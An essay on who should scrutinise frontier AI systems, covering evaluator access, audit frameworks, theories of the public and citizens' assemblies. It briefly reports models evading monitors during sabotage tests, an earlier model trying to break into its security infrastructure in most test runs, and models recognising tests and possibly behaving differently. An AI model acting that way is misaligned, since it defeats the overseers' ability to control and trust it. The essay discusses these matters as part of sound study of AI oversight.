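# Who should count as the public for scrutiny of advanced AI systems

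## What does outside scrutiny of an AI system consist of?

Outside scrutiny is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by people who do not work for that company. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run most of the safety tests on their own models and keep most of the records. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the tests, risks and safeguards, but few people outside the company can check it.

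OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, two days before the model GPT-6 Astra was released, illustrates the difficulty. It states that OpenAI believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI reached that view under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules on how dangerous a model may be before it needs stronger protection. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

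OpenAI reported that in tests that try to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another set of tests tempted the models to break into the security infrastructure around them when they should have been doing an assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Some outsiders helped attack the safeguards before release, but the figures are OpenAI's own.

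### What an outsider would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of material that a company could open to an examiner. Those most directly relevant to the Astra claim fall into seven groups.

| Material | What it would let an outsider check |
|---|---|
| The released product | Whether an ordinary user can get past the refusals |
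| Raw model outputs, including those of a version without safeguards | How much hacking the model can do once nothing holds it back |
| Internal test results, with prompts, scoring rules and logs | What was in the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, and whether OpenAI scored the rest soundly |
| Usage logs | Whether anyone misused the model after release, and whether the monitors noticed |
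| Training records | Whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and whether OpenAI really paused certain training for two weeks after a security incident, as it reported |
| Weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model | Whether the model has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| Staff interviews | Whether engineers had doubts, and what managers did about them |

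People with access only to the released product use the model through the company's filters and usage limits, which can hide its capabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model into three grades. With black-box access, an examiner can question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer. White-box access is complete and allows the examiner to train the model further and see what changes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer built and tested the system. Much of the information in the table is of this kind, and an examiner cannot get it by questioning the model.

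Checking an AI system's test results can require access to its training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had come to light more recently. Outsiders who can't see the training data have to trust that the model hadn't seen the new material either.

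Even good access leaves gaps. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check* that nobody outside a company can confirm that the system under test is the one the public is using, or that the transcript of the test is complete. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, recognised tests than it had seen in the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Companies also make ordinary mistakes. The change log of the online system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) shows that on 22 September, nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test because of a misconfiguration that a reader with only the card could hardly have spotted.

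### Finding facts, judging them and forcing a response

An outsider who had everything in the table could determine, or nearly determine, what Astra does. Someone would still have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decide what happens if it is not. People often treat these three tasks as one and call it scrutiny or accountability.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens defines a person or body as accountable to a "forum" when it has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. The forum might be a parliament, a court or a journalist. Openness alone does not meet this definition, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular forum examining it.

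The first task in scrutinizing Astra is to rerun the hacking tests, try attacks that OpenAI did not think of, and read the logs of the requests that got through. This is work for security researchers and statisticians, because a randomly chosen citizen would not have the skills to do it.

Their answer might be that roughly one forbidden request in twelve gets past the model's own refusals, and that further filters then stop most of those. Whether the remaining risk is "sufficiently" small depends on how much weight to give a hospital whose systems an attacker breaks into, and defenders who could find their own flaws sooner with Astra's help. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interfere with some legitimate defensive work at launch. A security researcher can inform this choice but has no special authority to make it. The people who would bear the harm or lose the benefit also have a claim to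 be heard.

Neither group can make OpenAI do anything. Only a government, a court, or someone else whose refusal could hurt the company can do that. Officials in Washington used such power in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at their request while assessments took place (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their hacking abilities. Bovens describes a similar division of labour in public administration. Ombudsmen and audit offices expose waste and suggest improvements, but they usually cannot enforce their suggestions, so parliament has to put pressure on the minister.

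Technical testing and judgement overlap. A tester who decides which attacks to try has already judged which harms count, and OpenAI's Critical threshold is a judgement expressed in technical terms. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and ruled on the result.

Still, a good deal of scrutiny stops at the first task. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and Ojewale (2024) reviewed audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. One audit that had an effect was by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which had the power to punish as well as investigate, and fined TikTok over its use of children's data. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses the same review and repeats its warning about "audit-washing", where a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without becoming so.

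### Why developers keep material back

The most serious worry is theft of the weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, remove the safeguards and share it, and nobody can recall the copies. With a model like Astra, that would harm everyone, so keeping the weights secret benefits the public as much as it benefits OpenAI.

An almost equally strong reason to withhold findings is that they can contain dangerous details. A tester who studies a model's filters learns how to get around them, and a leak of those findings would help attackers. During OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws in the software it was attacking, and in early September the company was still reporting them to the software's maintainers. Publishing them before they were fixed would have been reckless. Once a fix is released, this reason mostly no longer applies, so it is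 a better argument for delaying publication than for withholding findings permanently.

Usage logs contain what people typed, some of it intimate, and privacy law protects users by limiting who may see it. Those limits are barely relevant to most of the other rows in the table.

Trade secrecy mainly benefits the company, whose competitors would like to know how it designs and trains its models. Even grey-box access can reveal some of this. Charnock and colleagues cite work that used a model's word probabilities to infer its size and architecture. But Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (large language models, the kind behind chatbots) that knowledge of training methods also makes it easier for malicious people to build a similar system.

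Withholding information to avoid embarrassment protects only the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates documents about a company's governance as fairly low in security sensitivity, but notes that they can damage its reputation. Charnock and colleagues count reputational damage from news of worrying model behaviour among the security risks of wider access. This seems a mistake, because bringing such news to light is a large part of the purpose of scrutiny. Anderljung and colleagues use the example of the tobacco industry, which hid evidence of harm for about fifty years.

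Outsiders can't tell why a company blacked out a paragraph. Brundage and colleagues think that many details should stay confidential, and they propose an expert examiner who sees the full record and could confirm that the company has cut only what it should. This is reasonable, but everyone else still has to rely on that examiner.

### The ASPIRE framework

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed an early framework, ASPIRE, which sets six requirements for effective outside examiners: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise. They had in mind the American energy company Enron, whose auditors missed a long-running fraud. The auditors were too close to management, had reasons not to criticise it and worked to formulaic standards.

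Access means much of what the table above contains. A searching attitude means being willing to go beyond standard tests and try to break the model. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and a developer could likewise prepare a model for tests it knows are coming. Proportionality means examining riskier and more novel models more closely, much as a new aircraft design gets more scrutiny than a change to an old one.

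For outside scrutiny to be independent, the developer has to give up some control over four decisions: who examines the model and for what pay, which questions they ask and methods they use, what they may see, and where the results go. Anderljung and colleagues regard control over access as close to a veto. Scrutiny also requires resources, including money, computing power and time. It needs expertise from many fields because no single team knows enough, and some of that expertise, such as knowledge of biological weapons, may exist only in a few government bodies.

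On time, at least, practice has fallen well short. The 2023 recommendation was six months or more of outside testing before release. Two years later the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues report. (An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models, usually by agreement with the developer.)

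A bigger gap in the framework is that it contains very little about whom the scrutineers represent. It defines an outsider as anyone the developer does not employ, so a government agency, a professor and a private consultancy all qualify if they are skilled, free of the developer's control and able to keep a secret. It does call for expertise from diverse cultures and demographic groups, but the purpose of that diversity is to examine models from more angles. A team of consultants could meet all six requirements and have no obligation to anyone whom an Astra-assisted attack might hurt. That may be fine for fact-finding, but it is a serious omission when judging whether the risk is acceptable. Anderljung and colleagues also concede that scrutiny has an effect only if it changes decisions, and that regulators and the public may need more power over developers before it can force a response.

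### Legitimacy, capture and security risk

A body that judges on other people's behalf needs legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of the word: having the right to rule, and being widely believed to have it. Most scrutineers do not rule anybody, so legitimacy here means that those affected have good reason to accept a body's findings or judgements, and perceived legitimacy means that they do accept them. Enron's auditors, for example, had only perceived legitimacy during the years when investors accepted their word without good reason.

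Scrutineers can lose legitimacy through capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines regulatory capture as the process by which special interests influence state intervention of any kind. The paper argues that capture is more likely when innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and an industry knows more than its regulator, all of which are true of AI. Scrutineers outside the state can be captured too, so capture here means any bending of a scrutineer towards the interests of those it examines, whether through selection, money, information or dependence on future access. Even without a bribe, an evaluator who hopes to see a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the field's independence and the state of its science, just as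 Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with evaluators.

Security risk is the chance that giving access leads to theft, leaks, misuse or harm to third parties. It tends to rise with the depth of access and the number of people who have it. But deeper access also improves fact-finding, and including more people may make the scrutiny more legitimate.

Four routes could give outsiders a view of the evidence, and each defines "the public" differently. For a citizen panel, organisers choose ordinary people by lot and check them for conflicts of interest, and the panel then hears evidence, deliberates and reports. Accredited researchers are specialists whom a regulator approves to receive a company's non-public data, as the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already provides for the largest online platforms and search engines. Unions, and the works councils that employees elect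 in many European firms, can use legal rights to information and consultation to find out what an employer is doing with AI. Open publication makes material available to everyone, and ranges from a system card to open weights, which let anyone run, study and alter the trained model.

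## Who could "the public" mean?

People who call for public scrutiny of AI rarely say which people they have in mind. Menezes and Pozen (2025) argue that public law, the law governing what the state does, similarly appeals to "the public" imprecisely and with little attention to the values, views and votes of actual people.

Before a group can decide anything democratically, somebody has to settle who belongs to it. The group can't settle this by voting, because a vote already needs a list of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Most writing on it concerns elections. Examining a developer's evidence is a smaller power than voting on its plans, but the same possible definitions of "the public" come up.

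### The main candidates

The widest definition comes from the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) defines it as the idea that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. The American political scientist Robert Dahl, whom many credit with the modern version, applied it to governments and thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also noticed that it could have odd results, such as giving a resident a vote on schools but none on zoning, or giving more say to people who pay more tax. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

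The philosopher Robert Goodin added a logical difficulty in 2007. If only the people actually affected by a decision may take part in it, nobody can list the participants until the decision is made, but the decision depends on who takes part. His solution, restated in *Democratically Binding* (2011), is to include everyone whose interests would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. That means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. Owen's *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends a narrower version, limited to people actually affected, against the charge of incoherence.

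Goodin thinks including too many people does no harm, because voters with no stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. This argument doesn't apply to scrutiny of AI systems, because each extra person who can copy a model's weights increases the risk of a leak.

The all-subjected principle is narrower. *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle* (Inoue 2024) states that political power is justified only if everyone subjected to it has a guaranteed right to vote. Roughly, people are subject to a decision when they have to obey it. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius 2024) looks for the most credible account of being subject to a decision and concludes that even the best one has serious difficulties. It suggests treating the principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

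The most familiar candidate is the citizens of a state. Goodin calls the theory behind it "communitarian". It holds that history, territory or shared sentiment fixes who the members are, and that democracy concerns only how they decide. He rejects it because, if it were right, nobody could have campaigned for women's votes in the name of democracy. This is a good objection to the theory, but citizenship still has a practical advantage because citizens of a democracy can elect a government with the power to force a company to respond.

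In *The Public and Its Problems*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1927) defined the public as everyone affected so much by the indirect consequences of other people's transactions that "it is deemed necessary to have those consequences systematically cared for". emptywheel's *The Public in Dewey's The Public and Its Problems* (2020) gives the example of a neighbour whose ugly fence lowers the value of the houses nearby. The neighbour and the fence-builder made a deal that suits them both, but the people next door had no part in it.

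Kant and Bentham both thought of the public as readers. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Kant described the public use of reason as a scholar's use of it before the whole reading world. His *Perpetual Peace* (1795) adds the test that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. A ruler could apply this test privately, without publishing anything. Bentham, writing about parliaments in the same period, wanted actual publication, because people with great power and great temptation to abuse it deserve distrust. He did not expect everyone to read the proceedings. Most people would have no time, others would borrow their opinions, and a few would judge for themselves, so better information for the few would improve the opinions that others borrowed. He allowed secrecy where publication would help an enemy or needlessly hurt the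 innocent, which is similar to the case for withholding unpatched software flaws and users' conversations today.

Finally, experts might stand in for everyone else. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that modern life was too complicated for citizens to hold a worthwhile opinion on every public question, and he preferred government by specialists. *Experimental Publics*, a study of how outsiders test generative AI, contrasts his view with Dewey's. Dewey agreed that experts should carry out inquiries, but he thought their expertise lay in finding facts, and that ordinary people could judge how those facts bore on their common concerns. He said the masses would live under an oligarchy if they had no chance to tell the experts what they needed.

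Goodin accepts proxies for people who cannot act for themselves, such as children, the infirm elderly and future generations. He calls these proxies guardians and requires them to know the interests of the people they represent and to be willing to pursue those interests even when they conflict with their own.

### Five people and one model

Suppose an American company is deciding whether to release a model. A subscriber in Berlin will use it. A worker in Nairobi labelled its training data for a contractor. The company trained it on the work of an illustrator in Toronto and runs it in a data centre next to someone's house in Virginia. After release, criminals will use it to break into a hospital's computers in Lisbon, and a patient there, who has never used AI, will miss an operation. Each of these five people is a citizen of the country they live in.

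| Who counts as the public | Subscriber | Labeller | Illustrator | Neighbour | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the decision might affect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone who has to obey the company | No | In practice, yes | No | No | No |
| Citizens of the company's country | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Dewey's public | Not as a customer | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone who can read what is published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
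| Experts acting as proxies | No | No | No | No | No |

The all-subjected principle gives the strangest results. The subscriber can cancel, but the labeller can't easily refuse instructions without losing an income. The labeller therefore comes closest to being under the company's authority, even though the instructions come through a contractor. The patient may suffer most but has no claim, because the company never gave the patient any instructions.

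Dewey's definition suits the patient and the neighbour best. The subscriber has a contract and can protect that interest directly, but might also belong to Dewey's public in another role, such as a voter misled by AI-written propaganda. The labeller has an employment contract but is not a party to the deal between the company and the contractor, and that deal may affect how much the work pays.

Nobody can identify the Lisbon patient before the release, so a rule that admits only identified victims would admit this one only after the attack. Goodin's "possibly affected" avoids this problem but admits everybody. Dewey saw a related difficulty, which is that a scattered public has to recognise itself before it can say what it wants. Patients in Lisbon and in another city might never learn that the same model had helped both attackers. They would need the results of scrutiny to find out that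 they shared an interest in having it.

If the public means anyone free to read published documents such as system cards, it includes all five people. But the labeller might be under a confidentiality agreement, and the patient has no reason to read one. The illustrator would find little in most cards about whose drawings the company used.

### Do affected people have a right to scrutinise AI?

The case that they do can be set out in five steps.

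1. A developer's decisions shape what other people can do, or the conditions in which they do it.
2. When some people set the conditions of others' lives and the others have no say in return, that is domination, and it is unjust.
3. People whose lives a developer shapes should therefore have a real influence on its decisions.
4. They can't use that influence sensibly without knowing what the system does and what risks the developer has found.
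5. The developer holds most of this information and has reasons of its own to keep some of it back.

Affected people are therefore entitled to have someone outside the company examine the evidence, and to learn enough of the result to judge it.

The first three steps are close to the argument in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024), which takes its account of domination from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. Its examples include search engines, social media feeds and the software that Dutch authorities have used to look for benefit fraud. The fourth step resembles the philosopher Seth Lazar's requirement, quoted in *Experimental Publics*, that reasonably competent members of a governed community must be able to tell that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.

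The argument depends mostly on its second step. Every business affects other people a little without dominating them, as when a bakery closes on Mondays. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that Young leaves it somewhat open how much influence is too much. They also accept that an AI system does not dominate citizens if their elected government ordered its use, since the citizens had an indirect say. A strong American regulator might therefore satisfy the argument for the neighbour in Virginia, but it would not do so for the labeller in Nairobi.

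The argument also assumes that a private company can owe people what a government owes them. Dahl's and Goodin's versions of the all-affected principle cover only governments. Most other contributors to the book that Fung and Gray introduce extend it to companies, charities and even individuals. Fung and Gray give the example of a billionaire in a novel who cools the planet by firing sulphur into the sky from Texas. It would be strange if people in countries that suffered worse storms had a claim against him only if he held public office. A developer whose model can break into hospital computer systems worldwide is in a similar position.

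Influence also comes in degrees. It can be a vote, a right to speak, or only a duty on the decision-maker to consider the effects. Fung and Gray add that the principle is more naturally read as giving people influence in proportion to how much they are affected, though this is harder to put into practice than giving each person one vote. An article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin (2026) starts from a similar question about who is affected by AI and how deeply. It argues against leaving the decisions to AI executives, engineers, shareholders or elected officials. A right to have evidence examined is one of the weaker forms of influence, so it needs less justification than a veto over the release, and it does not give each of the five people a right to see the weights.

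Wielinga and Buijsman think that having a say matters even when it leaves the outcome unchanged. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. People may value a hearing for its own sake, or, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, they may have satisfied themselves that there was no better division. In either case, the experiment measured perceived legitimacy, which a company could raise by holding a hearing that had no influence on anything.

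### Himmelreich's objection

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is the best-known opponent of this line of thought. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) raises five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the demand has weak grounds, because AI is not the sort of thing that needs democratic legitimation. He also argues that broader participation duplicates existing institutions, creates injustices by consuming resources, and is morally short-sighted, with oversights and moral problems of its own. Finally, he considers it the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the demand. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

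On the first complaint, Himmelreich accepts that something with a pervasive effect on people's lives needs legitimation, but says that AI never has such an effect by itself because it always works inside an institution that already has the power. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a search engine or a social network could not exist without its algorithms, so there is no earlier institution to hold responsible. Their reply has become stronger since. Himmelreich published in January 2022, months before ChatGPT. Hospitals, schools and criminals now use the same general-purpose model, and no single institution among its users is responsible for what it can do.

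The complaint about duplication holds only if existing institutions do their job. Wielinga and Buijsman point to Dutch municipalities, where civil servants developed algorithms at their own discretion, without any policy decision by elected politicians. But this example may support Himmelreich's remedy as much as theirs, since he wants better control of civil servants.

His point about resources is the hardest to answer. The most marginalised people lack the time, money and connections to take part, and their absence distorts the result. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent those who cannot attend. Pay would help the labeller, but not a patient who is too ill to come or whom nobody has yet identified. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also aims for democratic legitimacy but proposes indirect oversight, for much the same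 reason: direct participation could be expensive, cumbersome and a heavy burden on citizens. It adds that AI may eventually make it cheaper for people to deliberate and to contest decisions.

*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes eight sceptical arguments of this general kind as initially plausible misconceptions. That seems too dismissive of the burden participation places on people. But Himmelreich objects to mass participation in decisions, and outside scrutiny can be much smaller. A few dozen well-chosen people could examine the evidence for a release without taking up the time of millions. The question then is who chooses them, and letting a regulator do so is compatible with Himmelreich's preference for better public administration.

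### Orderly deliberation or room for opposition

Even people who want the public involved disagree about what it should do. AI companies have mostly favoured orderly consultation. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme paid ten teams to design procedures for public participation. Anthropic asked a large group of people to suggest content for the written principles it uses in training, and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, held small focus groups with people from under-represented communities. In each case the organisers wanted to turn people's views into rules for a model.

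Deliberation among people chosen by lot is attractive because participants hear the other side and give reasons, and the company gets something it can use. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of OpenAI's teams and found that the project rested on shared assumptions that hardly anyone had stated. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, accept that deliberation is one part of democracy but deny that deliberation among people chosen by lot can stand for the whole. They cite President Macron's citizens' assemblies in France as evidence that the approach has not worked in practice.

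*Democratic Perspectives and Corporate Captures of Crowdsourced Evaluations* makes the sharpest criticism. It argues that when companies ask crowds to rate their models, they get a form of participation they can absorb, at the expense of dissent and disobedience. Its slogan is "contribution is capture", because contributors give time, labour and data to a process that serves the company. A community college student who joined a public testing event made a similar complaint in an interview for *Experimental Publics*, suspecting that the companies valued participants' data more than their feedback.

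This definition of capture is too broad. Someone who reports a fault to a company helps it, but can still denounce it the next day. In the sense that matters for scrutiny, contributors are captured only if their judgement shifts in the company's favour. The criticism is stronger when it concerns the agenda. When a company asks an illustrator how its model should answer questions about art, it has already decided that it may train on the illustrator's drawings. Artists have raised that issue in other ways, through lawsuits, public call-outs, bans on AI images on art-sharing sites, and "data poisoning", which means altering images so that they spoil a model's training.

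Opposition has weaknesses too. It favours people who can organise, such as artists, over those who can't, such as scattered patients. Opponents also often lack the facts they need. Artists who sue, for example, need to know what was in the training data. Dewey did not think the two approaches were incompatible. He wanted conflicts brought into the open, where people could appraise the rival claims and discuss them in the light of wider interests. For AI, that would mean letting opponents help set the questions before anyone deliberates about the answers.

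*Experimental Publics* argues that temporary groups form around the testing of AI systems, and that there is no single public interest already there to be measured. Through the testing, these groups work out what counts as harm and who has the authority to say so. The study draws on 28 interviews with professional, amateur and educational "red-teamers", who try to make AI systems misbehave, and on observation of a large public red-teaming event in 2023. One industry organiser said that safety "needs to be defined continuously by a broad range of people".

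The study distinguishes two kinds of feedback from such groups, and the same event can yield both. Instrumental feedback turns people's concerns into data, such as the rate at which a model breaks its rules, which developers use to improve the system. Deliberative feedback uses a single bad answer to start a public argument about priorities and power.

This describes well how people discover harms that engineers had not thought of. It is less convincing as an account of who the public is, because the group is whoever turns up. One participant said that many people in their community had never heard of the 2023 event. Another organiser thought the public did not care about design details and "just want to be protected". Testers usually have only black-box access, so they can't tell how often criminals have already misused the model.

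### The public that each route assumes

A citizen panel usually treats the public as the citizens or residents of some territory, because the organisers need a population to draw names from. A panel in the United States could include the neighbour in Virginia but not the other four, who would depend on witnesses to speak for them. A lottery could in principle cover the whole world, which would bring the panel much closer to Goodin's public. Citizen panels also assume that orderly deliberation is the right way to judge, so their critics will ask who sets the agenda.

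Accredited researchers are experts acting as proxies, so Goodin's two conditions for a guardian apply to them. A security specialist may know exactly how an attacker would get into the Lisbon hospital but nothing about working conditions in Nairobi. A researcher's willingness to press an unwelcome finding depends partly on who controls their next grant and dataset.

Unions and works councils rest on something like the all-subjected principle, since they represent people who must follow an employer's orders. That gives them a strong claim to scrutinise AI at work and a weaker one elsewhere. The labeller works for a contractor, so a works council at the developer's offices may not represent them, and a freelance illustrator has no employer to consult them. Members' interests can also conflict with those of outsiders. For example, a building workers' union may support a data centre that the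 neighbour opposes.

If the company publishes openly, it addresses the readers Kant and Bentham had in mind, and testers can form a group without anyone's permission. All five people may look at what it releases, but in practice they would rely on the few who, in Bentham's account, judge for themselves. Those few choose which questions to pursue, so they might spend months on the model's hacking skills and never ask who labelled its data.

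## What can citizens chosen by lot judge?

Political scientists call a citizen panel chosen by lot a minipublic. It usually has between a dozen and a few hundred members, whom organisers select to resemble a population. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are minipublics. The best-known are Irish, because two of them led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

### How organisers build a panel

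The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents one case from the first letter to the final vote. EPFL is a technical university in Lausanne, and its AI Center organised the assembly with the University of Geneva for the French-speaking part of Switzerland. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. Each address got a letter asking the recipient to fill in a questionnaire about AI and say whether they would give up four days to discuss it. Only 734 people answered, and 177 of them volunteered.

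The organisers then set targets for age, sex, education and political position. They weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group as close as possible to all the targets, and drew names. When somebody dropped out, they drew a replacement the same way, until they had 40 people.

The 40 met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day they agreed rules for discussion, heard a lecture on how AI works and talked to two members of the Swiss parliament. More experts came on the second day, and small groups then wrote down the issues that mattered most to them. The assembly ended the weekend with eight clusters of issues, which it cut to five on the third day. On the last day they drafted proposals in small groups, argued over them together and settled disagreements by vote, with the text on a large screen so that everyone could see each change.

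Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, in which 40 members from 21 states met by video over eight days.

### Who volunteers, and how the lottery corrects for it

People who volunteer for four days of discussion differ from people who don't. In the Swiss case, 44% of those who answered the questionnaire had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers. People on the political right made up 11% of respondents but 7% of volunteers. The weighted lottery lowered the share of graduates to 37.5% in the final group and raised the share of people on the right slightly, to 8%.

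These comparisons start from the 734 people who responded and leave out the nine in ten who did not. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject discouraged some people who felt they didn't know enough about AI. A panel on AI risk would particularly want to hear from them. Balancing the panel by age and education won't make up for their absence if they differ from the volunteers in something nobody measured, such as trust in scientists.

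Assemblies chosen by lot are less representative when the lottery is not balanced. Lisbon's citizens' assembly did not balance its lottery, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that its members more often had white-collar jobs and had more formal education than the general public, much like elected politicians.

The usual correction is to set quotas, such as requiring 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Finding 40 volunteers who together meet every quota is a hard computing problem. Older programs built the panel one person at a time, picking at random from those who seemed unlikely to cause a broken quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) tested LEGACY, a widely used program of this kind, on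 data from ten real panels. In nine of the ten, some volunteers had almost no chance of selection.

Flanigan and colleagues designed a replacement, LEXIMIN, that considers whole panels instead of single people. It assembles a set of panels that all meet the quotas and gives each panel a probability. The probabilities are set to make the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. LEXIMIN then draws one panel at random using these probabilities. It doesn't need to list every possible panel, because a fairly small set can always give a result as fair as any. In one case 404 people volunteered for 40 places, so an equal lottery would have given each of them a 9.9% chance. The unluckiest volunteer had a chance of at most 0.11% under LEGACY and 4.7% under LEXIMIN.

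LEXIMIN is easy to manipulate because it raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). Someone who lies about having a trait that is rare among the volunteers could greatly improve their odds of getting a place. That would matter for a panel examining a powerful company, which might attract both the company's supporters and its opponents, but hardly for a panel on bus routes. An algorithm that limits only the highest chances tends to leave many volunteers with no chance of selection. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas allow, so that organisers would have only the quotas to defend if a company accused them of rigging the panel.

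Quotas also ensure representation only for the groups they specify. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel with the right shares of women and of young people can still have too few young women.

### How large a panel has to be

If a group makes up a tenth of the population and the draw is purely random, each seat has a 90% chance of going to somebody outside the group. The chance that a 12-seat panel includes nobody from the group is therefore 0.9¹², or about 28%. With 40 seats, it falls to about 1.5%. The table extends this calculation to smaller groups and larger panels, using the sizes of four AI panels that organisers have held or proposed.

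| Group's share of the population | Absent from a panel of 12 | Of 40 | Of 100 | Of 202 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 1.5% | under 0.01% | almost never |
| 5% | 54% | 13% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 89% | 67% | 37% | 13% |

A quota can ensure that a panel includes people with a particular trait, but only if the organisers thought of that trait. People who label training data, or who have missed an operation because their hospital was hacked, probably make up well under 1% of any country's population, and no organiser is likely to set a quota for them. Panels will nearly always have to hear from them as witnesses.

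A panel's size also affects its verdict. If 60% of the public would accept some risk, a random panel of 12 will start with half or fewer of its members willing to accept it about a third of the time. For a panel of 40, this happens about 13% of the time. Members may change their minds during the discussion, so the starting split does not settle the outcome, but two panels of 12 could easily give opposite answers to the same question by chance. It would be unwise to let a single panel of that size decide whether a company may release a model.

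### What has happened when panels discussed AI

Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised the People's Panel on AI in late 2023 to run alongside the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in selecting people by lottery, advertised the panel to an opt-in list of potential participants. Davies reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that more than 490 people expressed an interest, and the foundation drew 12 of them. They were evenly split by sex, aged between 22 and 70, and ranged from people who could explain how AI works to complete newcomers. An opt-in list is a weaker starting point than the Swiss addresses, since everyone on it had already shown some interest in taking part.

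The members had a two-hour video call and then spent four days in London, where they questioned experts and attended the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit. They presented their recommendations on the last day. The first was for a global governing body for AI (Davies 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* reports 11 members, so one may have dropped out. It also reports that an independent evaluator wrote an assessment.

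Four months later, Connected by Data (2024) wrote that the panel was "still having a ripple effect" on policy discussions. The organisers were judging their own work, and influencing discussions is a much smaller result than a new law or even a formal reply from a minister.

The Swiss assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent audit body to check compliance with ethical standards. At the end, 39 of the 40 members filled in a survey. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they viewed AI more favourably than before.

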